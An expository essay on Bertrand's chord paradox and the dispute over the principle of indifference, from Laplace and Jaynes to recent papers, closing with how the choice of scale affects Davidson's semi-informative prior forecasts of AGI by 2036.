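# Bertrand's chord paradox and the trouble with the principle of indifference

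## What did Bertrand show about choosing a chord at random?

Bertrand's paradox is a problem in the foundations of probability that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in his 1889 textbook *Calcul des probabilités*. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand gave three short calculations and got 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Each relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Since one rule gives three answers to the same question, something is wrong with either the rule or the question, and philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about which.

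In *Indifference* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen follows the historian Ian Hacking in tracing the principle of indifference to a memorandum that Leibniz wrote in 1678. Pierre-Simon Laplace made it the basis of probability theory in the early nineteenth century. He defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in its favour divided by the number of possible cases, provided the cases are equally possible, meaning that we are equally undecided about each. The principle was then usually called the principle of insufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921.

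The rule works well for a die. A die has six faces, exactly one will land on top, and nothing favours one face over another, so each gets 1/6 and an even number gets 3/6. Norton, in the teaching text *Problems for Probability*, points out that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them with vigour, so the equal probabilities reflect how the device works. But someone who knew only that a die has six faces would also say 1/6, from ignorance alone. Van Fraassen finds both lines of thought, not clearly separated, in the eighteenth-century writers. Only the argument from ignorance is the principle of indifference, and since both give the same answer for a fair die, the die is a poor test of the principle.

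### The cube factory

Van Fraassen's chapter gives a better test. A factory makes iron cubes with sides of at most 2 cm. What is the probability that a given cube has a side of at most 1 cm? Nothing favours one length over another, so intervals of equal length get equal probability (a uniform distribution). Lengths up to 1 cm make up half the range, so the answer is 1/2.

The same cubes have faces of at most 4 cm², and a cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when its face is at most 1 cm². With a uniform distribution over face area, the answer is 1/4. They also have volumes of at most 8 cm³, and with a uniform distribution over volume it is 1/8. Side, area and volume are three parametrizations, that is, three choices of the quantity used to describe the possibilities. Whoever knows one of them knows the other two, so the three descriptions contain the same information and the same ignorance.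 (A logarithmic scale would make them agree, so long as the cubes also have some minimum size.)

Bertrand's chord problem is harder to dismiss than the cube problem. One could argue that length is the natural way to measure a cube, but it is difficult to say which quantity is the natural one for a chord.

### Three calculations and one distance

Let the circle have radius R, and let d be the distance from its centre to the chord. By Pythagoras the chord's length is 2√(R² − d²). The side of the triangle is R√3. The chord is therefore longer than the side exactly when d is less than R/2, and the whole problem comes down to how likely d is to be that small. (Bertrand first put the question about a chord *shorter* than the side; the later literature asks about a longer one.)

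In the first calculation, the chord's endpoints are random. Because the circle is symmetric, we can fix one end and let the other fall anywhere on the circumference with uniform probability. An inscribed equilateral triangle with a corner at the fixed end divides the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than the triangle's side exactly when its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

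The second calculation makes the chord's distance from the centre random. By symmetry, the chord's direction can again be fixed. The chord then crosses the radius perpendicular to it at a point chosen uniformly between the centre and the circumference. Half of that radius lies within R/2 of the centre, so the probability is 1/2.

The third method uses the chord's midpoint. Every point of the disc except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so we can choose a point uniformly by area and draw the chord with that midpoint. The chord is long if the point falls inside the concentric circle of radius R/2, which has a quarter of the disc's area, so the probability is 1/4.

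Each method also produces a distribution over d, so the three can be compared directly. The area under a density curve over an interval is the probability that d falls in that interval. In the midpoint method, a thin ring at distance d from the centre has an area proportional to d, so midpoints are more common further out, and the density of d is 2d/R². In the endpoint method, d = R cos a, where a is half the angle that the chord makes at the centre and is uniform between 0 and 90 degrees. Near the rim, where a is small, a given change in a changes d very little, so probability is concentrated there and the density is 2/(π√(R² − d²)).

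| What is uniform | Density of d, from 0 to R | Probability that d < R/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second endpoint, along the circumference | 2/(π√(R² − d²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre, along a radius | 1/R | 1/2 |
| Midpoint, over the area of the disc | 2d/R² | 1/4 |

The first density rises from about 0.64/R at the centre and grows without limit towards the rim, while the third rises from zero to 2/R. Both have the same median, with half of all chords lying more than about 0.71R from the centre. They still give different answers to Bertrand's question because they distribute the nearer half of the chords differently.

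So the arithmetic contains no contradiction. Cufaro Petroni (2018) shows this in *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* by using one distribution in two of the calculations. If the chord's midpoint is uniform over the disc, its distance from the centre is not uniform, and using the true density of that distance in the second calculation also gives 1/4. The answers conflict only when someone makes a different quantity uniform each time and calls each choice "at random".

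### Why equal intervals do not stay equal

Another of Bertrand's examples shows the same problem without geometry. If we choose a real number at random between 0 and 100, the probability that it exceeds 50 seems to be 1/2. But the number exceeds 50 exactly when its square exceeds 2,500. The squares range from 0 to 10,000, so choosing the square uniformly instead gives a probability of 3/4.

The numbers from 0 to 10 have squares from 0 to 100, while the numbers from 90 to 100 have squares from 8,100 to 10,000. If the two intervals of numbers are equally probable, the same probability is spread over 100 units of squares in the first case and 1,900 in the second. In general, if y is a steadily rising or falling function of x, the density of y at any point is the density of x divided by the steepness of the function there. A uniform x therefore gives a uniform y only if the steepness is constant,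 so that the graph is a straight line. Changing centimetres to inches keeps a uniform distribution uniform, but changing sides to volumes, or distances to areas, does not. Cufaro Petroni calculates the density of the squares as 1/(200√y), which makes the probability of exceeding 2,500 equal to 1/2 again.

Squaring whole numbers does not change their probabilities. Among the integers from 1 to 100, fifty exceed 50, and fifty of their squares exceed 2,500. Each integer has probability 1/100, and so does its square. Relabelling the faces of a die is harmless for the same reason. A single real number, however, has probability zero, so probabilities depend on how one measures intervals.

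Bertrand wrote that "choose at random" is not a sufficient instruction when the number of possible cases is infinite, and that nobody can assign the probabilities until someone makes the question more precise. He had taken the epigraph of his first chapter from Lagrange, who remarked that the only difficulty in estimating a probability is enumerating the cases.

There are more than three possible answers. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes the principle of indifference to demand only that the distribution stay the same when the circle turns, and proves that this leaves every answer from 0 to 1 open. A chord whose direction is chosen uniformly is certain to be long if we always put it at a distance of R/4 from the centre and never long if we always put it at 3R/4, and mixing the two methods gives any probability in between. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's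 Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, tries to rule out at least one of Bertrand's own candidates, the midpoint method, because it gives probability zero to the set of all diameters, which share a single midpoint. But the diameters are the chords with d = 0, and each of the three densities gives zero probability to any single value of d, so the objection would rule out all three methods if it were good.

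### Are these three different questions?

Most people who meet the paradox soon reply that Bertrand asked three questions and got three correct answers. Choosing two points on a rim, sliding a ruler across a disc and dropping a pebble into a disc are different procedures, so they need not produce long chords equally often. Louis Marinoff defended this reply in a 1994 paper that, according to Shackel, found fairly wide acceptance. Marinoff called Bertrand's problem vaguely posed and distinguished chords generated on the circumference, outside the circle and inside it. He then added four more versions and allowed that there might be infinitely many. He argued that each version has one answer, which the principle of indifference gives without trouble. Caputo and Buonocore still defend the reply in *Bertrand's paradox, principle of indifference and frequencies* (2025), where they resolve the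 paradox by specifying the random experiment and the device that carries it out.

This is plainly right as a statement about procedures, but it may not rescue the principle. Van Fraassen objects that the principle was supposed to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one. If somebody must first tell us which quantity is uniform, the problem is already definite and the principle adds nothing. Marinoff quoted the passage just before this objection but, as Shackel observes, did not answer the objection itself. Shackel suggests on his behalf that giving a chosen quantity a uniform distribution is itself a use of the principle. That is fair, but it is a much smaller use than Laplace had in mind.

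Shackel's own argument begins with what makes a question incomplete. "What does Fred weigh?" has no answer until we know which Fred is meant, because there is no Fred in general. Marinoff's argument requires "a chord chosen at random" to be incomplete in the same way. Shackel denies that it is, because he thinks there is random choice in general. He compares Bertrand's question to asking the way to the river bank, which is still one question even if several paths lead there. The comparison gives him little support, because several paths can all lead to the river, but the probability Bertrand asks for can't be 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 at once.

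Shackel has a better argument, which works even if Marinoff is right that the question leaves the method open. In that case we don't know which method produced the chord, so the principle of indifference should apply to the methods too, a step Shackel calls meta-indifference. If Bertrand's three methods get equal weight, the answer is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which is 13/36. But other methods are possible. A longer list would generally give a different average, and an infinite family of methods has no more of a natural uniform distribution than the chords had. The paradox therefore recurs for the choice of method, and applying indifference again would only move it to another level.

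A defender of Marinoff can answer that if averaging over methods yields no definite number, then there is no general probability of a long chord, and we cannot fault the principle for failing to find one. Shackel admits that the matter is finely balanced at this point. He resists this answer because the principle was supposed to need only equal ignorance, which we have here.

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, reject an assumption in Shackel's argument. They state the principle for spaces that have symmetries and a measure that those symmetries leave unchanged, called the Haar measure. On a circle, for example, this is arc length, which rotation does not change. The principle gives equal probability to sets of equal measure. People tend to add a second assumption, which Gyenis and Rédei call labelling invariance. It holds that if we rename the outcomes one for one,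 the uniform distribution under the old names will match the uniform distribution under the new ones. The cubes and the squares show that the two need not match. On this reading, Bertrand's paradox proves that labelling invariance fails but does not refute the principle. Renaming the outcomes also does not affect what happens to the chord, because carrying the old measure over to the new names gives the old probabilities.

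Sorin Bangu had tried to block the paradox in 2010 by questioning whether relabelling preserves randomness. Gyenis and Rédei argue that this can succeed only trivially, and *Bangu's random thoughts on Bertrand's paradox* (2010) holds that the assumption Bangu doubted is provably true.

Gyenis and Rédei disagree with Shackel less than the titles of their papers suggest. He too says that on a continuous set one can apply the principle only relative to a given measure. He adds that the set of chords has no natural measure of its own, so a person who knows only that the chord is random does not know which measure to use. Gyenis and Rédei can reply that the principle was never meant to choose the measure. Shackel can reply that this was its whole purpose, and the history from Leibniz to Laplace supports him. Gyenis and Rédei also concede that no way of spelling out the principle can make its probabilities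 descriptively accurate or predictively successful. In Buffon's needle problem, for example, ignorance does not determine which quantities to treat as uniform to match experiment. The problem is to find how often a needle crosses a line when dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines one needle-length apart. If the position of its centre and its angle are uniform, the answer is 2/π, about 0.64, and van Fraassen reports excellent agreement between experiments and Buffon's calculation. But Cufaro Petroni shows that if the sideways positions of the two ends are uniform instead, the answer is 1/2.

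In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) gives the newest defence of the different-questions reply, answering Shackel's 2024 book. He separates an "easy" problem, what object makes the chord, from a "hard" one, what "at random" means for that object. A stick thrown across the circle, two pebbles on the rim and a pebble inside the circle are different objects, with the answers 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Even a stick can be thrown in endless ways, each with its own distribution of landing positions, and averaging over them risks Shackel's regress. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that the regress stops because any average that treats stretches of equal length alike is uniform, so all such averages give 1/2 for the stick.

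He also proves a limit to this approach. Suppose we had no notion of equal length and wanted probabilities that stayed the same when we cut the range into pieces, stretched or squeezed them, and put them back in any order. On a range from 0 to 2, swapping equal pieces forces the distribution to be uniform, so the part from 0 to 1 has probability 1/2. If we then squeeze that part into the interval from 0 to 1/2 and stretch the rest to fill the gap, the interval from 0 to 1/2 has probability 1/2, but the uniform distribution gives it 1/4. No distribution stays the same under both operations, so we cannot determine from indifference alone which intervals count as equal.

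Sassoli de Bianchi fully accepts this point of Shackel's and takes it as a reason why any solution must first specify the object. He thinks it is largely a matter of taste whether one then calls the paradox solved or the question incomplete. The consequence for the principle of indifference is more serious, because on either description ignorance alone does not give a person a probability. Jaynes (1973) disagreed. He held that Bertrand's problem is well posed as it stands and that symmetry alone supplies what seems to be missing.

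## Does Jaynes's appeal to symmetry single out one answer?

Bertrand's question does not give the size of the circle, its position or the direction from which we look at it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), used these omissions as premises, whereas most earlier writers had taken them as a sign that the question was incomplete. He argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on anything the question leaves out, so it must stay the same when we turn, resize or move the circle. He called such a set of changes a transformation group. He claimed that requiring the answer to stay the same under these changes is enough to make Bertrand's problem well posed, meaning that its statement fixes exactly one answer.

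This is still a principle of indifference, but Jaynes applied it to problems rather than events. He agreed with the critics that indifference between events is dangerous, because we have only intuition to judge which events are equally possible. He proposed instead that if we have the same information about two problems, we must assign the same probabilities in both. For example, someone who works out the odds of a poker hand does not know the order of the deck before the shuffle, so the odds must be the same for every initial order. That requirement leads to the usual odds without a separate judgement that all hands are equally likely.

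### From three symmetries to one half

Jaynes restated the problem as tossing a long straw onto a circle of radius R and counting only the tosses that cross it. He described each chord by its midpoint, at distance r from the centre and in direction θ, and looked for the density f(r, θ), the probability per unit of area. Each step of his derivation combines two equations. The first relates two versions of the problem and holds with or without symmetry. The second expresses the claim that the two versions are the same problem.

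Jaynes first applies rotational symmetry. Two observers watch the toss with an angle α between their lines of sight. A midpoint in direction θ for one is in direction θ − α for the other, so their densities for the midpoint, f and g, satisfy f(r, θ) = g(r, θ − α). But both observers face the same question with the same information, so f and g must also be the same function. Both conditions can hold for every α only if f does not depend on θ.

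For rescaling, we draw a smaller circle of radius aR around the same centre. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, and the two chords share a midpoint. If h is the density for the small circle, then inside that circle

f(r) = h(r) × 2π∫f(u)u du, with the integral running from 0 to aR.

The factor after h(r) is the probability that a chord of the large circle has its midpoint inside the small one. Since the small circle poses the same problem on a reduced scale, a²h(ar) = f(r) as well. Eliminating h, differentiating with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives r f′(r) = (q − 2)f(r), where q is a positive constant. The solution with a total probability of 1 is

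f(r) = q r^(q−2)/(2πR^q).

The probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction s of the radius from the center is then s^q. A chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint lies within half the radius from the center, so the answer to Bertrand's question is (1/2)^q.

Random endpoints do not fit this formula for any q. If the endpoints are uniform on the large circle, 1/3 of the chords pass within R/2 of the centre. Those chords also cross the concentric circle of radius R/2, but about 48% of them count as long for that circle. If the method gives 1/3 on one circle, it therefore gives a different answer on the other. The formula does give 1/3 when q = 1.585, but with a different distribution of chords. Bertrand's other two methods fit the formula, with q = 1 for a uniform distance and q = 2 for a uniform midpoint.

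Translation invariance fixes the value of q. Suppose a straw crosses two circles of equal radius whose centres are a distance b apart. The midpoint of its chord in the first circle lies at distance r from that circle's centre, in a direction at angle θ to the line joining the centres. The chord in the second circle is then at distance |r − b cos θ| from the second centre. As the straw varies, the midpoints fill a region of the first circle and a corresponding region of the second. Both regions correspond to the same throws, so they must have the same probability. The probability of a small region is proportional to r^(q−1) dr dθ, and the shift changes r without changing the widths dr and dθ. The two probabilities can therefore agree for every region only if r^(q−1) is constant, which requires q = 1.

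The density is now f(r) = 1/(2πRr). It grows without limit at the centre, where chords in every direction become possible, but multiplying it by the circumference 2πr gives a uniform distribution over distance from the centre and a probability of 1/2. Jaynes noted that translation is enough to determine this result without the rescaling step. Rescaling could still have contradicted it, leaving the problem with no solution.

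Henri Poincaré had already found, in 1912, the one distribution of lines in the plane that rotations and translations leave unchanged. Jaynes thought later writers ignored it because Poincaré had not explained why random lines should follow this distribution. Jaynes argued that they should because the problem does not mention the circle's position or size. The main dispute is over whether this is a good reason.

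### What throwing straws can show

Jaynes also tested his answer by experiment. He and Charles Tyler stood over a circle five inches across and threw broom straws at it until they had 128 hits. They sorted the chord lengths into ten groups, and the counts fitted his predicted distribution with an "embarrassingly low" chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit. That many hits is enough to distinguish between Bertrand's answers. If the true probability is 1/2, the standard error of the share of long chords in 128 hits is about 4.4 percentage points, so a share of 33% or 25% would be very surprising.

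Jaynes accepted that no argument from pure thought can guarantee the result of an experiment, and that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. But his derivation does show that if straws do not follow his distribution, they must produce different distributions on different circles. A person who can barely hit the circle does not have enough control over the straws to do that. In the same way, if some poker hands come up too often for a particular initial order of the deck, we conclude that someone has shuffled badly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how clumsily thrown straws land, but it is no evidence that Bertrand meant such throws by "at random".

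Even for straws, 1/2 is only a limiting value. Di Porto, Crosignani and colleagues (2010), in *Bertrand's paradox*, let a straw of length L land on a large floor with its position and direction uniform, and count a throw only if the straw itself crosses the circle at two points. A straw lying along a chord of length c can slide by L − c before it uncovers one end of the chord, so this rule discards more of the long chords than of the short ones. If the straw is at least as long as the circle's diameter, the probability of a long chord is

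(L/2R − √3/4 − π/6)/(L/R − π/2).

The probability of a long chord is about 0.10 for a straw as long as the diameter, 0.43 for one twice as long and 0.48 for one five times as long. A straw no longer than the triangle's side cannot produce a long chord. Di Porto and colleagues call their formula the natural solution of the paradox, but its value depends on the straw's length, and Bertrand did not mention a straw.

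Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, checked the dependence on length. They photographed 3,600 throws and had a computer draw circles of various sizes at random places on the photographs, so that they could use one set of throws to test many ratios of circle size to straw length. The share of long chords followed the predicted curve and approached 1/2 for small circles. It departed from the curve when the circle's diameter came close to the length of the straw and most throws no longer counted. Liu and Adams think the most likely cause is the limited size of the photographs. They conclude that nobody can test Jaynes's proposal by itself, because the outcome also depends on which throws one counts and how one analyses them. One could add that their computer, by placing the circles at random, supplied some of the uniformity that the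 throws were meant to reveal.

The finite length of the straws does not refute Jaynes, but it shows that his result is about infinite lines in a plane. Liu and Adams observe that he must have extended each straw into a full line to get his formula, in which case it doesn't matter whether the straw itself reaches both sides of the circle. Shackel takes Jaynes's answer to be exactly 1/2 for finite straws too, which is right if we extend the straws and wrong if each straw must itself span the circle.

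### The same symmetries with darts and sticks

The most direct attack on the derivation accepts all three symmetries. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that each of Bertrand's answers follows from them, depending on how we imagine someone choosing the chord. He points out that Jaynes changes the meaning of a symmetry halfway through. In the rotation step, two observers describe the same circle and chord, but in the translation step the circle itself moves, and we have to decide what happens to the chord. If a straw marks the chord, the straw clearly stays where it is, so the chord has a new midpoint.

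Drory then imagines a straw that turns freely around a dart. We throw the dart, and if it lands inside the circle, we rotate the straw until the dart is at the middle of the chord. If we now move the circle a little, the dart stays where it is, so the midpoint stays at the same point on the floor but the chord changes. Translation invariance now requires equal areas to have equal probability wherever they lie. That makes f constant, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

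The argument about the darts doesn't depend on throwing them, and Drory did not report doing so. He did test random endpoints, by standing a thin pointed stick upright on the circumference of a circle and letting it fall. If we resize the circle, the new circle must still touch the old one at the point of release, and a given direction of fall makes a long chord in both circles or in neither. If we move the circle, the point of release must stay on its rim, so we can only rotate the circle about that point. Invariance under those rotations makes the stick's angle uniform, which gives a probability of 1/3. In 700 trials the stick fell across the circle 363 times and made 123 long chords, or 0.339 of the total chords. This result fits 1/3 as well as Jaynes's result fits his different answer, and the stick lays down an actual chord, as a straw does.

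A defender of Jaynes can object that these are the same symmetries in name only. Someone who throws straws need not know where the circle is, but Drory's dart-thrower has to adjust the straw to fit one particular circle, and Drory's stick must start on the rim, so most translations are not allowed. The defender is right that only Jaynes's distribution will do if "at random" means that lines fall without regard to the circle, but Bertrand's question does not state that condition.

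Shackel had made the same complaint in more general terms. Jaynes's translation step pairs each chord of one circle with the chord of another circle that lies on the same line, and then gives the paired sets equal probability. The pairing makes sense when one straw crosses both circles. But Bertrand asked about a chord of any circle, and nothing in his question implies that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses chords in all the others along the same line. On this view, Jaynes correctly answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. Extending the straws to infinity does not help, because selecting chords by infinite lines is still one particular way of selecting them.

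Jaynes offers a partial reply in his closing remarks. He argues that people do not seriously pose problems they believe have no answer, so we should presume that a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise, and we may look for a reading of the question that yields one. His own reading also has some support, because a chord is part of a line and only one distribution of lines stays the same under every motion of the plane. Of the ten authors he surveyed, only Émile Borel had preferred one of Bertrand's answers, and it was the one Jaynes reached. But presuming that a solution exists does not show which one is right, and Drory's procedures satisfy their own versions of the symmetries equally well. Shackel admits that he has not proved that every symmetry argument must fail.

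Jaynes also knew of a case his method could not handle. Richard von Mises had asked how likely a mixture of wine and water is to be at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. Jaynes suspected that this problem leaves out so much that no distribution could satisfy all the invariances the omissions imply. So a problem's omissions may determine an answer, as he believed they did for the chord, or they may rule out every candidate.

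Drory wants to keep the method. A person who throws straws does not choose midpoints directly, so it is hard to see which quantity the principle of indifference should make uniform. The symmetries of the throw supply the density without guesswork, but only once we know that we are throwing straws.

### Averages and entropy

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, try to single out one answer without moving the circle. They note that a stick's path is determined once it has left the thrower's hand, so our ignorance is about how the person throws. They therefore average over every way of throwing, defined as a probability distribution for the stick's position along a diameter.

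There are infinitely many such distributions, so Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi begin with a simpler set. They cut the diameter into n equal cells and consider only the distributions that are uniform over some of the cells and zero on the rest. There are 2^n − 1 of these, one for every non-empty choice of cells. With four cells there are fifteen, and the long chords are those in the two middle cells. Each cell appears in the list in the same way, so on average each has a probability of 1/4 and long chords have a probability of 1/2. Larger values of n give the same result, and with enough cells such a distribution can come as close as we like to any other. The same procedure gives Bertrand's other answers for two pebbles on the rim or one inside the circle. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi rely on the finite lists to avoid Shackel's regress.

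The answer depends on which quantity we cut into equal cells. We can also describe the same stick by half the angle that its chord makes at the centre, which lies between 0 and 90 degrees. If we cut that range into equal cells and average as before, the answer for the stick is 1/3. Jaynes has the better argument for using equal distances, because they stay equal when the circle moves. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi choose the distance because it is a simple description that suits the problem.

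A 2023 paper in the journal *Mathematics* derives a fifth answer by maximising the entropy of the chord's length. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and over a bounded range the uniform distribution has the most. Chord lengths run from 0 to 2R, and the long ones run from R√3 to 2R, so the probability is 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13. Choosing length is defensible because Bertrand's question is about length. But the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the parametrization, and maximising it for the distance from the centre gives 1/2 again. The result also fails Jaynes's rescaling test. If chord length is uniform on a circle, then among the chords that cross the concentric circle of half the radius, about 24% are long relative to that smaller circle, rather than 13%.

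### Indifference as swapping names

These proposals all add something to the principle to try to get one number out of it. In *The Principles of Probability*, the mathematician Jason Swanson asks what follows from the principle alone. He writes both the evidence and the conclusion as sentences in a formal language. Under his version of the principle, if we exchange some names for others of the same kind throughout the evidence and the conclusion, the probability must stay the same. Suppose we know only that a ball is either red or blue and not both. Exchanging "red" and "blue" gives back the same evidence, so each colour must have probability 1/2.

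For a quantity on a continuous range, this requirement is much weaker. If all we know about a number c is that it lies between 0 and 1, there is nothing to exchange it with, and the principle permits any distribution. If we now define a second number, d = 1 − c, we can swap the names c and d, so the distribution of c must be symmetric about 1/2. If we instead define d by a function that swaps the numbers below 1/3 with those above it, the same reasoning gives c a probability of 1/2 of being below 1/3. *The Principles of Probability* explains this by a loss of information. Once c and d have the same standing in the evidence, we can no longer tell which was the original number, so the definition has changed the problem.

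Similarly, if the language for the chord problem has names only for a disc, a triangle and a chord, no two of them can be swapped and every probability is allowed. Swanson adds names for the regions of the disc, locating each relative to a reference point on the rim. The only swaps that preserve this evidence rotate all the regions by the same angle. The principle therefore requires only rotational symmetry, which leaves every answer from 0 to 1 open.

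Jaynes's other two symmetries add no constraint here, because the evidence concerns only one disc, and if we move or enlarge that disc, its named regions move or grow with it. To get 1/2, we would have to add a second circle and assume that the same random line cuts both, an assumption Shackel could not find in Bertrand's question.

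## How does the probability of AGI change when ignorance is spread over years or over compute?

Someone forecasting when a new technology will arrive has no equivalent of the circle that Jaynes could turn, resize and move, and must decide whether to spread ignorance over years, researchers' work or something else. Tom Davidson faced this choice in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He set out to estimate the probability that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, given that nobody had done so by the end of 2020. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

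Davidson's figures are forecasts from March 2021, deliberately based on very little evidence. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Since then this person has heard only how much time, research and computation went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how we turn ignorance into probabilities.

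### Sixty-four failures

Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that a sunrise has the same unknown probability p every day, and he applied the principle of indifference to p by giving it a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had seen one success and one failure before the real observations began.

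For AGI, each year since 1956 is a failed trial. After 64 failures, the probability of another failure is 65/66, then 66/67 for the year after. When we multiply the fractions for the sixteen years to 2036, almost everything cancels and leaves 65/81, or about 80%. So the rule gives a probability of about 20% for AGI by 2036.

The same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, since the probability of ten failures in a row is 1/11. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast, and that someone who starts out too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

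The 91% also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials there are five in the first decade, and the probability of AGI is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. With monthly trials there are 120, and the probability is 1 − 1/121, or 99%. This happens because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 1/2 probability of success, however short the trial is. The forecast for 2036 barely changes, from 19.5% with two-year trials to 20.0% with monthly ones, because after so many failures the two imaginary observations hardly matter. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a correction for events that occur over time.

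The rule also involves a choice of scale. Laplace made p itself uniform, but we could instead make its odds, p/(1 − p), or the logarithm of the odds uniform. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that maximising entropy does not settle the choice, because the result depends on the scale, just as it did for chords. Statisticians have two other standard ignorance priors for p. The Jeffreys prior is uniform over the arcsine of the square root of p, and with it Davidson gets an 11% probability of AGI by 2036 instead of 20%. Haldane's prior is uniform over the logarithm of the odds, and after a single year of failure it makes us certain that AGI will never come.

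### A rule with four inputs

Davidson's response is to keep the form of Laplace's rule and replace its fixed numbers with four inputs. One is the date from which we count failures, and another is the trial definition, the amount of time, research or computation that counts as one attempt. The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the probability that the first attempt succeeds. Finally, the number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly we hold that opinion. We pretend to have seen v successes in vN trials before the start. After n real failures, the share of successes is v/(vN + n), so the probability that the next trial succeeds is

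E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. To see what v does, suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 failures follow. With v = 1, the probability for the next trial falls to 1/200. With v = 0.1 it falls to 1/1,100, which Davidson considers much too large a change, and with v = 10 it falls only to 1/110, which he considers too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. With v = 1, N is also easy to interpret, because there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

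For calendar years, Davidson sets the first-trial probability at 1/300 and considers anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. He bases this on comparisons between AGI and other things people have tried to do. For example, he lists eleven major achievements of science and engineering that took a median of 75 years, and he cites a finding that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He describes all these arguments as fairly weak.

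With N = 300, v = 1 and 64 failures, the probability of success in the next year is 1/364. The probability of sixteen more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. This is low mainly because the first-trial probability is low, since without any failures the chance for sixteen years would still be only about 5%. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gives 1.5%, and 1/100 gives 8.9%. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), from the research group Epoch AI, considers the choice of comparison cases, together with the adjustments for other trial definitions, the most important part of the framework.

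The start date matters less, unless we move it very far back. If we count from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, there have been about 7,000 failed trials and the probability by 2036 drops to 0.22%. This treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 2010s, so Davidson also tries weighting the early years, with the average weight since 1956 set at 1. If the weights follow world population, the years before 1956 amount to 168 trials and the probability is 2.9%. If they follow economic growth, there are 220 trials and the probability is 2.7%, and if they follow technological progress, there are 139 and it is 3.1%. Spreading ignorance over years therefore still requires deciding how much each year counts.

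### Smaller trials and different trials

Davidson's framework does remove the dependence on the length of a trial, because we choose the first-trial probability only after deciding how likely success is over some longer period. Suppose we keep an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years but count in months. There are 3,588 months in 299 years, 768 failed months before 2021 and 192 more months to the end of 2036. The probability is 192/(3,588 + 768 + 192), which is 4.2% again because every number is twelve times larger than before.

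In a footnote, Davidson calls this a trivial change of trial definition. It divides the same quantity into finer or coarser pieces, so the ratio of trials between any two periods stays the same. Going from a calendar year to a researcher-year (one year of work by one researcher) is not trivial, because it changes the quantity being divided, and some calendar years contain far more research than others. The first change is like measuring a cube's side in different units, and the second is like measuring its volume instead. The framework deals with the first and leaves the second to the forecaster's judgement.

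The choice of trial definition can have a very large effect. When Davidson keeps Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and varies only the trial definition, the probability of AGI by 2036 ranges from 14% to 71%. The highest figure comes from counting each researcher-year as a trial. He doesn't trust these numbers, because 1/2 is much too high. More sensible first-trial probabilities narrow the range but don't eliminate it.

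His preferred research trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He sets the first-trial probability so that a typical field would get the same forecast as it does when the trials are calendar years. He takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the rate for American research and development as a whole between 1930 and 2014. But he estimates, mainly from counts of published papers, that AI research grew at about 11% a year, so a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

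We can check the result with the calendar formula. The 64 past years now count as about 159 and the 16 future years as about 40, so the probability is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, which agrees with Davidson's own figure. The forecast doubled from 4% because of the information that AI research had grown faster than research in general. The choice of research rather than time as the scale did not cause the increase, since at a constant growth rate every calendar year contains the same number of trials. A person who counted calendar years and began with a first-trial probability of about 1/122 would get the same 8%. Faster growth can raise the forecast only so far, because it multiplies the past failures as well as the future attempts. With 16 future years out of a total of 80, no constant rate can give a probability above 20%.

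The last definition uses compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to develop an AI system. A trial is a 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop a single system. The table gives Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 under each definition.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
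| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest development compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

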